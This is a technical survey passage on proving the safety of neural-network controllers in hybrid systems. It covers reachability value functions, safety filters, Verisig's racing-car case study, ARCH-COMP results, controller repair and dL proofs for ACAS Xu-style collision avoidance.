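On the ice, full braking is always the car's best input. If the car can't stop in time, it reaches the obstacle with a squared speed of v² − 4(d + 40). If it can, this expression is at most 0, so we can use the expression as V on the ice. At the edge, where d = 0, it equals v² − 160. Full braking on the dry road keeps v² − 16d constant, so carrying the edge value backwards gives V = v² − 16d − 160 on the dry road. This satisfies the equation, since 2v · (−8) + (−16) · (−v) = 0.

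### Which jumps the controller decides

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions* (Borquez, Peng and colleagues, 2023) extends this calculation to systems with several modes and resets. At a jump, V takes its value from the state after the reset. If the jump is forced and has only one possible outcome, then V(q, x) = V(q′, R(q, q′, x)), so the jump condition holds automatically.

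When there is a choice, the value depends on who makes it. Borquez and colleagues write their equations for reaching a goal, but the table restates the rules for avoiding failure.

| Jump | Value before the jump |
|---|---|
| Forced, controller picks the destination | Lowest V after any of the available resets |
| Forced, environment picks the destination | Highest V after any of the available resets |
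| Controlled, so the controller may also stay | Lower of the value of staying and the lowest V after a reset |
| Permitted, but outside the controller's power | Higher of the value of staying and the highest V after a reset |

The last rule is not in their paper, but it is needed for the permitted jumps in Prajna's model. For example, when the thermostat with the damper is at 19 degrees with the heater off, the state is safe if a controller decides when the heater starts, because the controller can start it at once. The state is unsafe if nothing guarantees a prompt start.

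Borquez and colleagues test the method on two aircraft on a collision course. The controller chooses when both begin an avoidance manoeuvre. They turn by 90 degrees, fly along a half circle, turn by 90 degrees again and continue straight. The model treats each 90-degree turn as instantaneous. Its state includes the second aircraft's position as seen from the first, so each turn is a reset that rotates this position. The first turn is a controlled jump, and the second is forced when the half circle ends. The second aircraft can choose its speed to cause a collision.

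An older method computes the unsafe set one mode at a time and repeats until nothing changes. It took three rounds and 16 minutes, while updating all the modes at every time step took 3.9 minutes. The two results differed at 0.043% of the grid points, which Borquez and colleagues attribute to numerical error.

### The cost of a grid

These computations store V on a grid, which has Mⁿ points in every mode if each of the n axes has M points. With 100 points per axis, the grid has 10,000 points for the car's two variables, 100 million for four variables and 10¹⁴ for seven. At 4 bytes per value, each mode needs 400 megabytes for four variables and 400 terabytes for seven. Computing time also grows in proportion to the time horizon and the square of the number of modes, since the computation may have to check jumps from each mode to every other.

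Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 16 in four dimensions and by 128 in seven. The time step usually has to be halved too, which doubles the computing time again.

Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, use the same value function to build controllers. The grid in the table's last row is from this paper, and the other three are from the earlier one.

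| System | Points along each axis | Points per mode | Horizon | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 301, 301, 11 | 997,000 | 5 s | 3.9 minutes |
| Robot jumping onto a platform | 51, 31, 21, 21 | 697,000 | 0.8 s | 7.5 minutes |
| Four-legged robot, earlier course | 40, 40, 72 | 115,000 | 45 s | 2 hours |
| Four-legged robot, later course | 70, 70, 40, 5 | 980,000 | 90 s | About 7 hours |

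The computations ran on different computers, so their times are only roughly comparable. Three of the grids have between 700,000 and 1 million points, although they differ in the number of variables. Adding variables was feasible only at a lower resolution, and the last grid has just five points for the robot's speed.

A grid also makes V approximate. A reset usually lands between grid points, so the computation must interpolate. A reset that stretches distances, as the walker's does, also magnifies the effect of errors in the state.

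### Replacing the grid with a network

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Local Control Barrier Functions for Hybrid Systems*, train a neural network to approximate V instead. They put the practical limit for grids at five state variables, and their racing car has seven. The network takes a state and a time as input and has three hidden layers of 512 units, or about half a million weights.

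Yang and colleagues first remove one of the two backward computations from the 2023 method. That method computed the states from which an unsafe switch is unavoidable, then refined the barrier to avoid them. They prove that excluding only the unsafe switching set itself and refining once gives the same largest set in which the controller can keep the system forever. A controller that can avoid the unsafe switching set forever never passes through a state from which entering it is unavoidable, so excluding those states in advance removes nothing more. For the car, it is enough to mark speeds above 12.6 m/s at the edge of the ice as failures. The remaining backward computation then gives v² ≤ 160 + 16d.

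Training needs no examples with known values of V. One loss term makes the network match the failure function at the start of the calculation, where the failure function counts both collisions and unsafe switches as failures. The other term penalises violations of the differential equation at sampled states and times. Training gradually extends the time range and starts from each mode's existing barrier, which is usually a better first guess than the failure function. The filter needs the gradient of V to choose an input, so the network uses sine activations, which can represent derivatives well.

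If the modes form a sequence with no loops, the method refines them from last to first, each at most once. With a loop, a change to one barrier can require changes to the others, and the process may never end. Yang and colleagues avoid this for a fixed task by treating each visit to a mode as a separate mode. On a race track, this covers a planned number of laps.

In the first experiment, a simulated car follows a slower one from rock to dry road to ice. Its objective penalises deviating from the desired speed and leaving an unnecessarily large gap. In the second, a model racing car has to complete a lap of a track with three levels of friction without touching the walls. One network handles the left wall and another the right. Yang and colleagues also tested model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step to plan some distance ahead.

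| Method | Cost when following | Lap time (s) | Solving time per racing step (s) | Safe in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 201.2 | 34.3 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Refined barriers, grid | 228.6 | Too many variables | – | Yes, when following |
| Refined barriers, network | 236.2 | 42.4 | 0.0080 | Yes |
| One barrier for all modes | 329.7 | 69.2 | 0.0084 | Yes |
| Separate barriers, not refined | 250.7 | No safe lap | 0.0082 | No |

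On the following task, the network's cost is 3% above the grid's, while the single barrier's is 44% above it. Predictive control performed best on both tasks, but each racing step took 0.72 seconds to compute and the controller was set to act every 0.1 seconds. With the same computer and software, it could therefore run in a simulation that waits for each result, but not on a real car. The unrefined barriers failed on both tasks, as the car-on-ice example suggested they would.

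### What survives the network's error

The theorem about the unsafe switching set applies to the exact value function, but the network only approximates that function. Yang and colleagues leave proving a guarantee for the trained network to future work.

Yang and colleagues measure the error on the following task, where they can compare against a grid solution. For the dry-road network, the mean squared error was 0.0019. The network wrongly classified less than 0.1% of the volume of unsafe states as safe and less than 12% of the volume of safe states as unsafe, so it errs mostly on the cautious side. But the car changes mode only where its position reaches the boundary between two surfaces, and that set of states has no volume. Errors confined to a thin layer around the boundary could therefore have a tiny measured volume even if the jump condition failed at many of the states where the car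 switches. They drew 25,000 of the 65,000 training states from near the boundaries to improve accuracy there. For the racing car, no grid solution exists, so the evidence is that the simulated car completed its lap without hitting a wall.

In the braking car example, a small error in the estimate of V can cause a collision. Suppose a network's estimate on the dry road is 10 too low. The network then certifies speeds up to √170 ≈ 13.0 m/s at the edge of the ice, which is 0.4 m/s above the true limit. A car crossing the edge at 13.0 m/s hits the obstacle at √10 ≈ 3.2 m/s, even with full braking.

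If someone could prove that the estimate is never off by more than 10, the filter could certify only states with an estimate of −10 or lower. A safe controller would then exist from every certified state. In the worst case, where the estimate is 10 too high, the car would have to enter the ice at 11.8 m/s or less.

Even with this bound, the filter might still not pick the safe input, because it relies on the gradient of the estimate. Suppose the estimate has a ripple in d, 0.1 high and repeating every 3 cm. The estimate's values are almost perfect, but its slope is off by up to 20, more than the true slope of 16. On half of each ripple at the edge of the certified set, even full braking makes the estimate rise, so the filter finds no input that satisfies the flow condition.

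A better way to get a guarantee is to treat the network as a candidate barrier, regardless of how well it approximates V. A verifier would then check the flow condition in each mode and, on each guard, that the new mode's barrier certifies every state that the old mode's network certifies. The second check has to use the barrier that the filter will apply in the new mode. On the three-surface road, Yang and colleagues trained the dry-road network first and used its safe set to train the one for rock, so if the dry-road network certifies unsafe states, the rock network inherits the error.

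Yang and colleagues trained the racing networks for a horizon of 20 seconds, but the lap took 42.4 seconds. An exact solution for 20 seconds would guarantee safety for the whole lap only if V had stopped changing by then.

### A filter that also corrects jumps

The 2026 paper by Borquez and colleagues uses V as a safety filter for an existing controller, which may be a neural network. With signs reversed to match the convention here, the filter works as follows:

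1. The controller proposes to jump or to stay in its mode. The filter evaluates V at the state that would follow and accepts the proposal if V ≤ 0. Otherwise, it chooses the option with the lowest V.
2. The controller then proposes a continuous input. The filter accepts it while V < 0. At V = 0, the filter applies the input that does most to keep V from rising.

Borquez and colleagues prove that a system that starts with V ≤ 0 stays there whatever the original controller outputs. The proof does not depend on the controller, so a learned one would need no verification of its own. The proof does require that V is exact and has stopped changing as the horizon grows, and that the equations of motion are correct. Unlike a scheme that hands control to a separate backup controller, the filter returns to the original controller as soon as that is safe.

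### A robot that cannot steer in flight

The first test is a simulated robot that hops on one leg. It weighs 1 kg and has a 0.5 m leg. Its state is the position and velocity of its centre in a vertical plane. While the foot is on the ground, the robot can push itself forwards and upwards with up to 30 N in each direction. It can't push backwards, so it can't brake. When its centre rises above 0.5 m, a forced jump takes it into flight mode, where it has no inputs.

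In flight, gravity alone determines the path, so V is positive if the path meets an obstacle or ends in a landing that the robot can't recover from. The computation for the stance mode starts from this value at take-off and works backwards through the push and the crouch before it.

Suppose the robot moves at 2 m/s towards a box 0.5 m wide, and the robot's centre must be at least 0.9 m high while it is over the box. (These numbers are made up, and gravity is taken as 10 m/s².) If the robot takes off with an upward speed of 3.5 m/s, its centre is high enough from 0.29 to 1.11 m beyond the take-off point. It must therefore take off between 0.29 and 0.61 m before the box.

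The robot also needs time to gain that speed. The quickest way is to drop freely for 0.20 seconds and then push at full force for 0.28 seconds, which takes it 0.31 m down and back up. It moves 0.96 m forward in that time, so it has to begin this jump between 1.24 and 1.57 m before the box. Other jumps have other ranges, and V accounts for all of them. Once the robot is too close for any jump, V is positive even though the robot is still standing on the ground.

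Borquez and colleagues tested two simple controllers that ignore the obstacles. One pushes the robot along the ground, and the other makes hops that are too low. Both hit an obstacle when run without the filter, but with the filter on, the robot crouched and jumped clear. The filter intervened earlier before the second obstacle than before the first, because the robot was moving downward when it landed from its first jump.

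The grid for V had a spacing of 0.05 m in position and 0.2 m/s in velocity. In the box example, taking off at 3.3 instead of 3.5 m/s lowers the top of the jump by 7 cm, so one grid step in velocity matters more than one in position. With V already computed, the filter took 0.16 milliseconds per decision.

### A spacecraft that must choose when to burn

In the robot's case, the filter had no discrete choice to make, because both jumps are forced. The second test is a spacecraft that flies near a satellite surrounded by obstacles. It has three modes:

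- Idle: the thrusters are off, and the controller may start them at any time.
- Thrusting: the controller can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² along each of two axes for 60 seconds, after which the thrusters shut down.
- Cooldown: the spacecraft drifts without power for 300 seconds and then returns to idle.

The first jump is controlled and the other two are forced. A timer records how long the current mode has lasted, so V depends on five continuous variables. Every burn commits the spacecraft to five minutes in which it cannot correct its path. For example, a leftover speed of 0.5 m/s moves it 150 m in that time, ignoring orbital effects. The value of V before the burn must account for this drift.

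The original controller did nothing. From two starting positions, the filter turned on the thrusters when necessary and kept the spacecraft clear of the obstacles. Each decision took 0.19 milliseconds.

As printed, however, the filter's rule for jumps has a gap in this case. V in idle mode includes the option of starting the thrusters, so a state with V = 0 may be safe only if the burn starts at once. The rule allows the spacecraft to stay idle because V ≤ 0. The proof relies on the continuous input to keep V from rising, but an idle spacecraft has none, so it drifts into a state with V > 0, from which even the best jump can't guarantee safety. Starting the best available jump slightly before V reaches 0 would fix this.

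### A learned walking controller

Neither filter test involved a learned controller, but Borquez and colleagues also worked with a real four-legged robot that can use a neural network to control its legs. A planner chooses the gait and sends speed and turning commands, and the network moves the joints to follow them. The planner uses a version of V that also requires the robot to reach a goal.

The robot has 12 joints, far too many for a grid, so the planner's model includes only position, heading and forward speed. The model treats any difference between the commanded and actual motion as a disturbance of at most 0.5 m/s. The system's safety therefore depends on how closely the network follows its commands. Borquez and colleagues chose the bound from experience and did not verify that the network stays within it.

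They ran 100 simulated trials at each of three levels of added disturbance. With no disturbance, every run reached the goal without a collision. At 0.2 m/s, every run reached the goal and 99% avoided collisions. At 0.4 m/s, 99% reached the goal, but only 81% of those avoided a collision. The corresponding figures were 48% and 44% for two versions of predictive control, and 15% for a planner that samples random trajectories.

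Borquez and colleagues give two reasons for the collisions. First, the added disturbance and the network's tracking error can together exceed 0.5 m/s, which breaks the assumption behind V. Second, the grid spacing of 0.1 m is coarse compared with the robot's deepest overlap with an obstacle, which averaged 0.048 m in these runs.

In ten reported trials on the real robot, people pushed and pulled it and the ground was slippery. The robot reached the goal every time without a collision, both with the network and with a conventional walking controller. Ten trials without a collision are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as about one in four.

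## A racing car: following reachable states forwards through mode changes

A forward method encloses every state the system can reach from its initial states, rather than working backwards from failures. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, the system is safe over the time period the computation covers. The method needs no barrier and analyses the trained network without changing it.

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) tries this on a small racing car. A neural network steers the car through a right-angle turn between two hallways, using only distances from a laser scanner. Ten times a second, the network sets a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side. The throttle is constant and takes the car to about 2.4 m/s.

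### Turning the network into modes

The verifier was Verisig, which Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) had introduced a year earlier. It turns the network into a hybrid automaton, so an existing tool for hybrid systems can analyse the network and the car together.

This works because the sigmoid function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ) solves a simple differential equation. For a neuron whose weighted input is r, let g(t) = σ(rt). Then

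dg/dt = r · g · (1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = σ(r).

After g flows for one unit of artificial time, it equals the neuron's output. For r = 2, it rises from 0.5 to 0.881. If r can be anything from 1 to 2, g ends between 0.731 and 0.881, so a tool that follows sets of states also bounds the output.

Each layer becomes a mode in which all its neurons evolve simultaneously. When the artificial clock reaches 1, the system jumps to the next layer. The reset map computes that layer's weighted inputs, then resets every g to 0.5 and the clock to 0. The last reset produces the network's output. The racing car's networks use tanh instead, so g starts at 0 and follows dg/dt = r(1 − g²).

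The conversion is exact, so any looseness comes from Flow*, the tool that encloses the reachable states. Flow* stores each set as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error. The polynomial can represent how the steering angle depends on the car's position, a relationship that is lost in a plain output range like the first one used for the racket.

The car's state must stay constant while the artificial clock runs, because the model treats each decision as instantaneous. The combined system therefore repeats a cycle in which the car drives for 0.1 seconds, the scanner model computes the distances, and the network's modes turn them into a steering angle. The network has two hidden layers and a tanh output, so each decision takes four jumps, which makes 280 in seven seconds. None of these jumps splits the reachable set, because the clock reaches 1 for every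 state at the same moment.

### Modes created by the scanner

The scanner's jumps can split the set of reachable states. Each ray measures the distance to the first wall it hits, and each wall has its own formula. For a wall at perpendicular distance d, the reading is d divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular. Up to four walls are in range in the turn, and fewer elsewhere on the track. In the turn, the directions to two corners determine which wall a ray hits.

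Each assignment of rays to walls acts as a mode. A change of mode changes only the formulas for the readings, not the car's position, speed or heading. Verification is difficult because the verifier doesn't know the car's exact state. Suppose the heading is uncertain by one degree. The smallest networks in the study use 21 rays, 11.5 degrees apart, so usually no ray is close enough to a corner for the wall it hits to be in doubt. The scanner's full 1,081 rays are 0.25 degrees apart, so about four of them could hit either of the two walls that meet at a corner. Treating each ray separately gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, though only five are possible because the rays are ordered by angle. Ivanov and colleagues describe the work as growing exponentially with the number of rays.

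Readings from rays at a shallow angle to a wall are also very sensitive to the car's heading. With a wall 0.75 m to the side, a ray at 10 degrees to it reads 4.32 m and one at 9 degrees reads 4.79 m. One degree of uncertainty in the heading therefore produces almost half a metre of uncertainty in the reading, and the network has to process that whole range.

### Carrying a set across a jump

The forward method repeats four steps:

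1. Enclose all the states that the system can reach by flowing for a short time.
2. Intersect this enclosure with the jump set.
3. Apply the reset map to the intersection and enclose the result.
4. Continue from the landing states in the new mode, and from the states that have not jumped in the old one.

The thermostat with the damper illustrates the first three steps. The room cools until the enclosure covers the whole guard, from 18 to 19 degrees. The landing states then range from 16.5 to 17.5 degrees. Some of them are unsafe, so the method detects the failure at the late jump.

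The fourth step takes the most computation. In the bouncing-ball example with the one-unit racket network, suppose balls are dropped from rest at every height from 1.7 to 1.8 m. After 0.59 seconds, the balls dropped from above 1.74 m are still falling, at 5.9 m/s, while the rest have bounced and are rising at 5.7 to 5.8 m/s. All of them are within 6 cm of the racket, but the set now consists of two pieces moving in opposite directions, and the verifier has to follow both.

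If every piece splits in two at each crossing, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces after ten crossings. A tool can avoid this growth by merging pieces into a single enclosure. However, the smallest box around the two groups of balls contains every velocity from −5.9 to +5.8 m/s, including that of a ball at rest on the racket, even though every real ball in either group is moving at 5.7 m/s or faster. If a ball at rest on the racket counts as unsafe, as it did for the learned player protected by a shield, the merged box causes a false alarm.

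Merging later adds fewer unreachable states. By 0.61 seconds every ball has bounced, and a box around all of them contains only balls rising at 5.5 to 5.8 m/s. The box still adds some unreachable states, because it pairs the height of the earliest bounce with the speed of the latest. The highest value of B in the box is −1.8 and the true maximum is −2.7, both safely negative.

Waiting doesn't help if the pieces of the reachable set never come back together. In an example from *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022), a robot passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. A single convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle between them, so the forward method reports a collision that can't happen. Rober and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from the obstacle.

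A third option is to split the initial states into small subsets and verify each separately, so that fewer of them straddle a jump set. Ivanov and colleagues did this in Verisig's first test, the Mountain Car problem. An underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another, and the model changes mode if the car reaches the end of the track. Most subsets took 8 to 15 minutes to verify, but those at either end of the starting range took up to 24, which they attribute to branching at the end of the track. Verisig proved that the car reaches the goal with a score of at least 90 from anywhere in 95% of the starting range. In the remaining 5%, the researchers found a starting position that scored 88.

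### Sixteen networks and seven seconds

The racing car could start anywhere in a 20 cm range across the middle of the hallway. Verisig had to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to reach top speed, turn and get about halfway along the next hallway. Ivanov and colleagues trained 16 networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. They divided the starting range into 40 subsets of 0.5 cm, or into smaller ones if verification failed. The times below are averages per subset.

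| Rays | Algorithm | Neurons in each of two layers | Networks verified | Hours per subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | DDPG | 64 | 2 of 3 | 1.1 |
| 21 | DDPG | 128 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 21 | TD3 | 64 | 3 of 3 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| 21 | TD3 | 128 | 2 of 3 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| 41 | TD3 | 64 | 98 of 100 subsets of one network | 3.3 |
| 41 | TD3 | 128 | 0 of 1 | – |
| 61 | TD3 | 64 or 128 | 0 of 2 | – |

For the 41-ray network, verification of two of the 100 subsets had not finished after 24 hours, which leaves 4 mm of the starting range unproved. The other 98 took more than 300 hours of computing in total, although an 80-core machine could run many at once.

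The network accounted for only about 10% of the verification time. Most of the rest was spent on the car and the scanner, where branching mattered more than network size. One network with 64 neurons per layer averaged 2.7 paths through the scanner's modes and took 2.4 hours per subset, while one with 128 averaged 1.6 paths and took 1.0 hour. Keeping the averages this low required starting subsets no more than 5 mm wide.

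### What the real car did

Ivanov and colleagues then ran the twelve 21-ray networks on the real car, ten times each in two versions of the hallway. In one they had covered most of the reflective surfaces, and in the other they had changed nothing. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall for seven seconds, which is a weaker requirement than staying 0.3 m away. Grouping their results by network gives these totals:

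| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the hallway resembles the model. The results from the covered hallway don't show this, because the verified networks did barely better there than the unverified ones, which may have been just as safe. In the unchanged hallway, the training algorithm predicted safety much better than verification did, and one verified network crashed in all ten runs.

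The crashes came from faulty readings. When a surface reflects a ray away, the scanner detects nothing there, and the verified model doesn't include such readings. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five random rays near the turn. Four networks then completed between 24% and 83% of their runs safely. The researchers couldn't train a network that tolerated the faults.

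Adding the faults to the model would bring back the choice between branching and merging. There are 20,349 ways to lose five rays out of 21, far too many to follow separately. A verifier could instead allow each doubtful ray any reading from the true distance to the scanner's 5 m limit. This avoids branching but includes many combinations of readings that never occur.

### The verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

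The racing car results show what was possible in 2019. An annual competition, ARCH-COMP, now compares tools for systems with neural network controllers on common hardware. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools and 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four of those tools on the same benchmarks, with nearly the same outcomes. Verisig took part in neither year. The competing tools pass sets or linear bounds directly through the network's layers instead of turning the network into modes.

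VerticalCAS is the only one of the 12 benchmarks in which the plant or the controller's logic changes mode. It models an aircraft collision-avoidance system with nine networks, and the last advice to the pilot determines which network gives the next advice. It runs in discrete time, and switching networks does not reset the aircraft's altitude or climb rate. In the other benchmarks, the only jumps are the regular updates of the controller's command, so none has an impact like the walker's foot strike.

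Some benchmarks have several versions, so there are 23 instances, eight of them from VerticalCAS. An instance counts as settled if the tool proved the requirement or found a violation.

| Tool | Year | Instances settled (of 23) | VerticalCAS instances settled (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 2026 | 21, one from a reduced starting set | 8 |
| CROWN-Reach | 2026 | 21 | 8 |
| JuliaReach | 2026 | 15 | 4 |
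| immrax | 2026 | 6, with continuous control | 0 |
| NNV | 2025 | 15 | 8 |

The three tools that settled all the VerticalCAS instances gave the same verdicts, with three instances safe and five unsafe. CORA and CROWN-Reach took less than half a second on each. But neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports this kind of system, so their developers wrote special algorithms for it. At each step, CROWN-Reach checks whether every state in the enclosure leads to the same advice. If so, the set doesn't branch.

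Each instance also assumes that the pilot follows a fixed rule, always choosing either the middle permitted acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer. The original requirement covers every sequence of permitted accelerations, so a violation under either rule also violates that requirement, but a proof under both rules doesn't cover a pilot who varies the response.

The single pendulum benchmark shows that even the jumps in a held command can affect the result. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach prove that the controller meets its requirement when it updates the command every 0.05 seconds. When the immrax developers model the same network as acting continuously, they find a run that fails.

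Training can also make a network easier to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds on a network trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds on one trained on sets of states instead of single points. The hardest benchmarks were a spacecraft docking task and a pole balanced on a cart. No tool settled the docking task, and only CORA settled the cart and pole, using a smaller set of starting states. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds of motion has to pass sets of states through the network 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent updates may loosen the enclosures.

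ARCH-COMP has a separate category for hybrid systems with nonlinear dynamics. A second *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) lists five tools in that category, including CORA and JuliaReach. Both also compete in the category for neural controllers, but the benchmarks there don't yet combine a learned controller with a physical reset.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a forward computation reaches an unsafe state, the action that caused it may have been taken many steps earlier. The car from the braking example, approaching the ice at 20 m/s, has to start braking 55 m before the obstacle. If it never brakes and its controller acts every 0.1 seconds, the last chance to prevent the collision comes about 28 control steps before it happens.

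In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the failed computation to find where to intervene. Their method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the state space into boxes, called policy cells, and output one fixed action in each. Their controllers are networks that learn by gradient descent but can be converted exactly into logic circuits.

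The fixed actions simplify the forward computation because the verifier doesn't have to bound the network's output within a cell. If a set of successor states spans several cells, ReachECO splits it at their borders. It can merge pieces that fall in the same cell, and full merging leaves at most one piece per cell.

The repair works as follows:

1. Follow the reachable boxes forwards until the controller's action could take one of them to an unsafe state.
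2. Look for a different action in that box from which the system can continue safely.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for a safe continuation that is one step longer.
4. Combine the changes found for different failures, which may require different actions in the same cell.
5. Patch the controller and resume the forward computation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The patch leaves every other cell unchanged, while retraining could introduce new failures anywhere. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe for the certified horizon. If the search tries every available action, it will find a repair whenever one exists under the verifier's enclosures. With looser enclosures, it may find none even when the real system could be made safe.

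They repaired unsafe controllers for adaptive cruise control, spacecraft docking and driving a car in two dimensions. Their model has a single differential equation and no resets, so the repair doesn't yet cover plants whose state jumps. To cover them, the forward computation would have to enclose the states after each reset, and an early repair could then change which jumps happen later.

### Seven seconds or for ever

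The racing car's proof covers only its first seven seconds. A barrier certificate has no time limit, because its conditions compare each state only with what immediately follows it. A forward computation can also prove safety for an unlimited time if its sets of reachable states stop growing. Kresse and colleagues certify a controller indefinitely when every state reachable at the next step is already in the set reachable at the current step, and no state reached so far is unsafe.

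For the original thermostat, the forward sets eventually cover 18 to 22 degrees in both modes. No flow or jump leads out of that range, so the room stays safe forever. The barrier from the first section certifies a slightly wider range, 17.5 to 22.5 degrees, without following the temperature over time.

The racing car keeps moving along the track, so its reachable sets can't settle in one place, but every turn is the same. If all the positions, speeds and headings reachable at some point in the second hallway had already been verified at the matching point in the first, the proof would repeat at every turn. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using the track's structure this way as future work. The computed enclosure would have to stay tight enough to fit inside the verified set, and a loose enclosure can grow even when the true reachable set doesn't. In the docking benchmark, simulated spacecraft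 appear stable, but CORA's enclosure grows too large to prove anything within 40 seconds.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, use a theorem prover to show that a car on a single-lane highway never collides with the cars ahead or behind, however long the trip. Their model allows the reaction time and braking force to vary. Such a proof covers a neural controller only if the controller's commands stay within what the model permits. When they examined the case study's learned controller and simulator, they found inconsistencies between the simulator and its specification, and many counterexamples that point to problems in the training environment.

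## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving a network's discrete decisions safe

The proof about the highway car holds for any length of time because it handles one control decision at a time. The same approach works when the controller chooses between a few fixed commands, so that each decision is a jump. Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-studied example. The system issues an advisory, such as a turn or a climb, which stays in force as both aircraft fly on until the next decision.

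### Research networks and fielded systems

US and international rules require airliners to carry a system called TCAS. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS uses hand-written rules that project both aircraft forwards. Its successor, ACAS X, is also an accepted international standard. Engineers derived ACAS X's advisories by dynamic programming, which works backwards in time like the value functions for the braking car. But ACAS X balances the probability of a collision against the nuisance of false alarms instead of assuming the worst case. One version, ACAS Xu, is for unmanned aircraft and can advise turns as well as climbs and descents.

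The networks in this section are research models. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, study networks that researchers proposed as a replacement for the large table of advisories in an early ACAS Xu design. The networks take up about a thousandth of the table's space. A collision they cause does not show that TCAS or the standardised ACAS X would fail in the same encounter.

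### The last advisory as a mode

The ACAS Xu networks advise the controlled aircraft, called the ownship, on how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. They choose among five advisories: a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second to the left or right, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", which commands no turn. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. When the aircraft are at the same altitude, τ is 0 and only five networks are in use.

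As a hybrid automaton, the system has these parts:

- The mode is the advisory in force.
- During flow, both aircraft move, the ownship turns at the rate of the advisory, and a timer runs.
- After one second, the system jumps. The network for the current advisory and τ reads the state, its output becomes the next mode, and the timer returns to zero.

The jump changes the advisory but not the position, speed or heading of either aircraft. The advisory works like the held command of a digital controller, except that it also determines which network computes the next advisory. The guard from "weak right" to "strong right" is the set of states where the weak-right network outputs "strong right". In one encounter that Bak and Tran computed, the system advised strong right, weak right, strong right and weak right in four successive seconds, so two networks alternated in computing the advisory.

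Two encounters with identical positions and speeds can end differently if different advisories are in force, so a safety proof has to account for the current advisory as well as the motion of the aircraft.

### What a check on one decision leaves out

These 45 networks are a standard test for network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes them, with ten properties that produce 186 checks, each with a time limit of about two minutes. Each network has 300 ReLU units, five inputs and five outputs, and the lowest output determines the advisory. One of the original properties requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

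A property like this covers a single output, so it doesn't show that the turn is early or sharp enough, or that the next network will continue it a second later. In one near collision that Bak and Tran found, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range and keeps the aircraft turning, but the two aircraft still pass within 309 feet of each other.

Checking the network's decisions one at a time would be enough if meeting the checked property at every decision guaranteed that the aircraft stayed apart. Finding such a property requires a proof about how the aircraft move between decisions.

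### A loop and its invariant

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for proving properties of programs that combine decisions with differential equations. Prebet and colleagues introduce it with a car at position p that must stay at p > 0. The controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds:

(v := \*; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T})\*

The program reads from left to right:

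- v := \* chooses any velocity.
- ?(p + Tv > 0) discards the run unless the condition holds.
- t := 0 starts a clock.
- The part in braces lets the car drive for any length of time up to T.
- The final star repeats everything any number of times.

The safety claim is

p > 0 → [program] p > 0,

where the square brackets mean "after every possible run". *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes this as the typical form of a dL safety proof: an initial condition, a loop of control and motion, and a safety condition. Because the drive can stop at any moment up to T, the claim covers the whole journey and not only the moments when the controller acts.

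The loop can repeat forever, so the proof uses a loop invariant rather than checking each pass separately. A loop invariant is a condition that holds at the start, still holds after any pass, and implies safety. Here the invariant is p > 0. After t seconds of driving, the position is p + vt, which lies between p and p + Tv. Both are positive, so p > 0 holds throughout the pass and at the start of the next one.

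The states that satisfy the invariant play the same role as the certified set of a barrier certificate. The induction is also similar, but it goes from one pass of the loop to the next.

### From a permissive controller to a condition on the network

The program contains a control envelope, which permits every action that passes a test, rather than a particular controller. People can write such tests by hand, and *CESAR* (2023) presents a way to compute them. In its example, a train must stop before a given point. The envelope always permits braking but permits acceleration only when the train is far enough from that point.

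If a network only ever chooses actions that the envelope permits, the envelope's safety proof also covers the network. For the car, a network π must satisfy

p + T · π(p) > 0 for every p > 0.

This condition no longer contains a differential equation, so an ordinary network verifier can check it. Suppose T = 0.5 and the network outputs −p − 0.1. The car moves from p = 1 to 0.45, which is safe, but it moves from p = 0.05 to −0.025, so the network fails the check. A network that outputs −p passes because the car always ends at half its previous position.

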